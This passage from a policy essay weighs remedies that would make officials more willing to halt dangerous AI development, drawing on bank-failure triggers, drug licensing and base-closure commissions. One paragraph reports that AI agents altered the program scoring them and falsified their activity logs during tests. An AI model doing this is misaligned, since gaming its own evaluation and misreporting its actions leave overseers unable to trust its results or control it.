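The law seems to have made regulators close banks sooner. *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?* (Balla, Prescott and Walter, 2015) compared bank failures in 1986–92 with those in 2007–13. In the earlier period, the average failed bank had capital of about −1.5 per cent of its assets in the quarter before it failed, so on paper it owed more than it owned. In the later period the figure was about +1.5 per cent. The analysis suggests that the triggers and higher capital requirements together also reduced the number of failures, though it could not separate this effect from that of the government's rescue programmes.

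Yet the insurance fund's losses rose from about 14 per cent of failed banks' assets to about 24 per cent. Balla and colleagues explain this by the gap between the recorded value of a failing bank's assets and the price they will sell for. Suppose a bank records assets of $100 million and capital of $2 million, so it owes $98 million. In a crisis its assets might sell for only $80 million. Even if regulators close the bank exactly when the law requires, the sale falls $18 million short of what it owes.

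*Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found the same weakness. Between 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell below the minimum. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. More than 80 per cent of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for more than a year on average. Regulators had discretion to act at that stage, but in many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until the last few days before the bank failed.

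Closing banks earlier may not have saved much money. A contribution to *History of the Eighties*, the proceedings of a symposium on that decade's bank failures, concluded that supervisors had mostly restricted troubled banks before the 1991 law would have required it. It also found that the law's closure rule would have saved little compared with the total cost of the failures. Those conclusions concern banks, and the evidence that delay was expensive is stronger for thrifts.

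In March 2023 two large banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, failed without reaching any trigger, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $22.5 billion. At the end of 2022, capital under a risk-weighted measure stood at 12 per cent for Silicon Valley Bank's parent company and 10 per cent for Signature, well above what the rules required. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that examiners had criticised both banks since 2018 over the risk that they would run short of cash. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, began an informal enforcement action against Silicon Valley Bank in July 2022 but had not completed it when the bank failed eight months later. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) took action against Signature the day before it failed. The triggers had changed how regulators handled low capital, but regulators still held back over problems that the law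 left to their judgement.

### How officials escape a trigger

An official who dreads using a trigger can change the measurement it depends on. On 9 May 2008 IndyMac, a Californian thrift, received money from its parent company. A regional director of the thrift regulator let it record the money as if it had arrived by 31 March, which kept IndyMac in the top capital category. The regulator closed it two months later. *Safety and Soundness* (2009), a review by the Treasury's inspector general, found that five other thrifts had backdated capital. The regulator's senior deputy director had ordered one of them to do it. The regulator let three others keep the false date and made only one correct its accounts. The regional director and the senior deputy director both ended up on administrative leave, so evading a trigger can bring blame too. But the IndyMac case came to light only because investigators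 read an auditor's notes after the thrift had failed.

Regulators and legislators can also change the threshold. Congress loosened bank rules in 2018, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve lowered the capital and liquidity requirements that applied to Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the bank's failure say, however, that higher requirements might not have saved it.

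A law can also be changed or never take effect. In 1994 Congress gave bank regulators much more freedom over when to enforce standards on matters other than capital, such as management. After the 2008 crisis, it told the Federal Reserve to write rules for intervening early on a wider range of warning signs. The Federal Reserve proposed rules in 2012 but never completed them. GAO has recommended a wider range of triggers for intervention since 2011, but Congress had not acted by February 2026. Officials can reasonably argue for caution, because the warning signs of the last crisis may not be the right ones to watch for in the next.

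Officials could use all these escapes with AI. A test score depends on who runs the test, for how long and with what tools, so a reluctant official could approve an easier version. Computing power is simpler to measure, but a fixed limit on it goes out of date as training methods improve. The government can also abolish a trigger. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a 2023 order by President Biden that made developers report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

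Unlike a bank's capital, an AI model may also interfere with its own measurement. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their activity logs during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A trigger would therefore need to rely on records that the model cannot access.

Writing about a possible government-run project, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring reports at regular intervals, each time computing increases by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. A developer or official would find it harder to evade all three conditions than one. The reports would start well before the level that forces a pause, so people would have time to act.

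### Licensing

Under a licensing system, development waits until an official gives permission. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a version with checkpoints where developers would have to make a positive case that the next stage was safe. An official who had to sign before training could continue would refuse if the danger were above 1 per cent, like the official who had to sign a release in the comparison with drug approval.

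Officials can refuse a company more easily before it has bought its computing power, when it would lose only its plans. A company halfway through training has already spent the money, so it will complain more loudly and the official will find it harder to refuse. A licence needed only for release comes even later, when customers may be waiting for the model.

A licensing official also faces a new kind of blame, for delay. Companies can draw attention to a delay by publishing how many days their application has waited, or by naming a hospital that wants the product. They can also lobby for exemptions, a narrower definition of what needs a licence, and deadlines for decisions. American drug companies began paying fees to fund the FDA's reviewers in 1992, and the agency accepted review deadlines in return. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline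 later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed the data.

In the imagined case, the developer's 10 units of pressure would raise the threshold from 1 to 11 per cent, so the official would let training continue. Licensing makes officials much stricter when they are under no pressure, but it also gives every developer a reason to pressure them.

### Giving the decision to an independent body

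Giving the decision to a board does not by itself change it. If five members split the blame equally, each expects 2 units for a halt instead of 10, but also a fifth of the blame for a disaster, so the threshold for ordering a halt is still 25 per cent. A board helps only if its members have less to fear from a halt than a politician does, but just as much to fear from a disaster.

*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) models politicians who want to be re-elected and bureaucrats who want to look competent. In the model, bureaucrats do better at technical tasks where ability matters more than effort, or where nobody is sure whether the person in charge has the ability. Judging whether an AI system is dangerous seems to fit both descriptions. Expert colleagues may also be able to assess evidence for a halt that the public never sees, so a bureaucrat who wants their respect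 has some reason to order a halt when it is justified.

An earlier version of the paper, Alesina and Tabellini (2004), adds conditions that conflict when applied to AI. Politicians are the better choice if no small, powerful group has a large stake in the outcome, and a halt plainly fails that condition. They are also better when a decision involves compensating losers or affects other policies. A halt may require compensation, and it could affect relations with China. One solution is to have a board decide whether a model is too dangerous and elected politicians decide on compensation and diplomacy. But Alesina and Tabellini find that politicians prefer to keep control of decisions that redistribute money, even when society would be better off if they gave it up.

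The American commissions on closing military bases show how politicians can be persuaded to give up control over a decision. For about a decade before 1988, the government closed hardly any large bases, because every base had members of Congress to defend it. Under the procedure Congress adopted in 1990, the defence secretary proposed a list of closures and an independent commission revised it. The president had to accept or reject the whole list. If the president accepted it, it took effect unless Congress voted all of it down. A legislator whose local base was on the list could denounce it and vote against it, knowing that the list would probably take effect anyway.

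The first four rounds closed 97 major US military bases, and Congress never rejected a list of closures. But politicians who bind themselves once can later decide not to do it again. Congress has refused to authorise another round since 2005, although the Pentagon has asked for one several times.

This procedure takes months, so it would be too slow for our official, but it would be better suited to writing triggers. A commission could propose a complete set of test limits for Congress to accept or reject as a whole, so a company that disliked one limit would have to defeat them all.

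A board whose members serve fixed terms and cannot take jobs with developers afterwards could also decide on individual halts. Suppose this cut the blame for a halt from 10 units to 4 and the developer's pressure from 10 to 2. The threshold would be 10 per cent without pressure and 15 per cent with it. The figures depend on members being able to serve out their terms, but in 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several independent agencies, including a nuclear safety commissioner.

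### Named decisions

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that organisations write down every consequential decision about frontier AI before acting on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. The public would see a summary, while a supervisor kept the evidence and the objectors' names. The government could classify a record's contents but not its existence.

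The proposal mainly concerns companies, but it also covers supervisors, whose decisions not to act would be recorded for review. This part is the most relevant to halts. Congress would have learned who wanted the Davis-Besse nuclear plant shut down, and what answer they received, if there had been a proper record of the meeting at which regulators dropped the shutdown order.

Like the written warning considered earlier, a record could lower the official's threshold from 25 to 11 per cent, but this depends on what counts as an answer to a warning. If a standard paragraph about "balancing all relevant factors" is enough to halve the blame, officials would learn to write one, and the threshold would go back up to about 22 per cent.

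The opposite danger is that officials order halts to protect themselves. Staff who know that investigators may read their warnings have a reason to warn about everything. An official who follows a warning can also say that the staff recommended the halt, which might cut the blame for it to 3 units. The official would then have reason to order a halt once the chance of disaster passed about 3 per cent. That threshold is still too high for the largest disaster, but far too low for one that would do only 500 units of harm, for which society should want a halt only above 10 per cent.

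Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this problem, and mention surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. They want reviewers to ask whether the official considered the evidence and answered the warning, rather than whether the outcome was good. They accept that this would reduce but not end defensive behaviour, and that the theories they draw on do not show that their measures would work. Three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the idea.

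American bank regulators have begun to try something similar. Since August 2023, FDIC examiners who find that a bank has left a serious problem uncorrected must consider enforcement action and, if they recommend none, must justify that to their managers in writing. GAO calculated that under this rule, examiners would have had to consider action against Signature Bank as early as 2019, though they could still have recommended none if they explained why. The FDIC has said it intends to go beyond requiring an explanation and expect examiners to act.

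The proposal also requires organisations to state whether they have ever used or tested their power to stop a system. A rehearsal could make a real halt less damaging. If officials had rehearsed the June 2026 order, they would have learned beforehand that Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones.

### Halts that cost less

An official could also face less blame if a halt did less visible harm. A halt with an end date lets customers and investors plan, and one that covers a single model or training run leaves most of the company's business unaffected. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body could extend.

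If training restarts automatically when a 60-day halt ends, an official who wants more time must sign a second order, after 60 days of complaints and perhaps without any new evidence. A developer that expects this has an incentive to cooperate slowly and wait for the halt to expire. If training can restart only when an official signs an approval, the halt becomes a licensing requirement. It would be better to end the halt when testers complete an agreed set of tests, with a final date in case they take too long.

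Compensation would reduce lobbying as well as blame. In the earlier example, it was worth spending $40 million to resist a halt. If the government covered three-quarters of the company's loss, that amount would fall to $10 million.

Paying for the whole loss would be a mistake, because a developer would then have less reason to be careful. The US government's compensation for bird flu is a better model. The government pays poultry farmers for the birds it orders them to destroy, but not for those that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who reports an outbreak early receives more. An AI scheme could pay a developer that reported a dangerous test result itself and refuse to pay one that hid it.

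Voters might resent taxpayers' money going to some of the world's richest companies, so the official could also be blamed for the compensation. Funding it through a levy on all frontier developers would avoid that and give each developer a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful.

Suppose that an end date and partial compensation cut the blame for our official's halt from 10 units to 4 and the developer's pressure from 10 to 3. The threshold would then be 10 per cent without pressure and about 18 per cent with it.

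### Gathering proof during the halt

A halt gives investigators time to find out whether the danger was real. In the imagined case, the half-trained model still exists, so outside testers could run a copy on isolated computers. The official should state before the tests which results would justify the halt and which would end it, because otherwise each side can claim that the results support its position. Medical researchers similarly register what will count as success before a trial begins.

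Suppose the tests have a 90 per cent chance of proving the danger if it is real. As before, proof removes the blame for halting and earns the official 20 units of credit, so the threshold falls from 25 to 15 per cent. But if the tests also have a 90 per cent chance of showing that there was no real danger when that is the case, and such a finding raises the blame for the halt from 10 units to 15, the threshold falls only to about 20 per cent. An official who cares only about blame therefore gains rather little from an honest investigation.

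The public gains more, because a mistaken halt can end sooner. If independent testers had compared Fable with other models in the first few days of the June 2026 order, the government might have had to produce better evidence or restore the model.

Testing works best on a finished model. If an official stops a training run before it has produced anything dangerous, testers can examine only the partly trained model. They would have to estimate what it would have become, and sceptics could reasonably reject that estimate.

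### Which remedies work against lobbying

The table shows the level of danger above which the model predicts a halt under each remedy, with and without the developer's pressure. All the figures are calculated from the invented ones above, so the differences between rows matter more than the exact numbers.

| Remedy | Without pressure | With pressure | Where the developer would lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
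| None | 25% | 50% | The official |
| Trigger with a waiver | 2% | 12% | The test, the limit and the waiver |
| Licence | 1% | 11% | Deadlines and exemptions |
| Independent board | 10% | 15% | Appointments and budget |
| Named record | 11% | 22% | What counts as an answer to a warning |
| Short halt with compensation | 10% | 18% | The size of the payment |
| Proof during the halt | 20% | 34% | Access to the model |

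If the developer pushes against a halt, none of these remedies would be enough on its own to stop a model with a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Only the board and compensation weaken the pressure itself, because the board makes its members harder to punish and compensation gives the developer less to fight for. A record helps indirectly if it also lists the developer's calls and meetings, because the official would then have to explain any change of mind that came after one of them.

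Combining measures works better. If the independent board decided on waivers from an automatic trigger, refusing a waiver would bring 2 units of blame and 2 of pressure. The threshold would be 4 per cent, so the imagined model would be stopped. The same arrangement would be too strict for a model that could do only 500 units of harm. The trigger should therefore cover only abilities that could lead to the largest disasters, and officials should decide on lesser dangers case by case.

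Developers would then focus their pressure on the people writing the trigger. Congress found it easier to agree on a procedure for closing military bases before anyone had seen a list, since many legislators could hope that their own bases would be spared. By contrast, only a handful of AI developers are at the frontier, and each can make a good guess at whose model will reach a proposed limit first.
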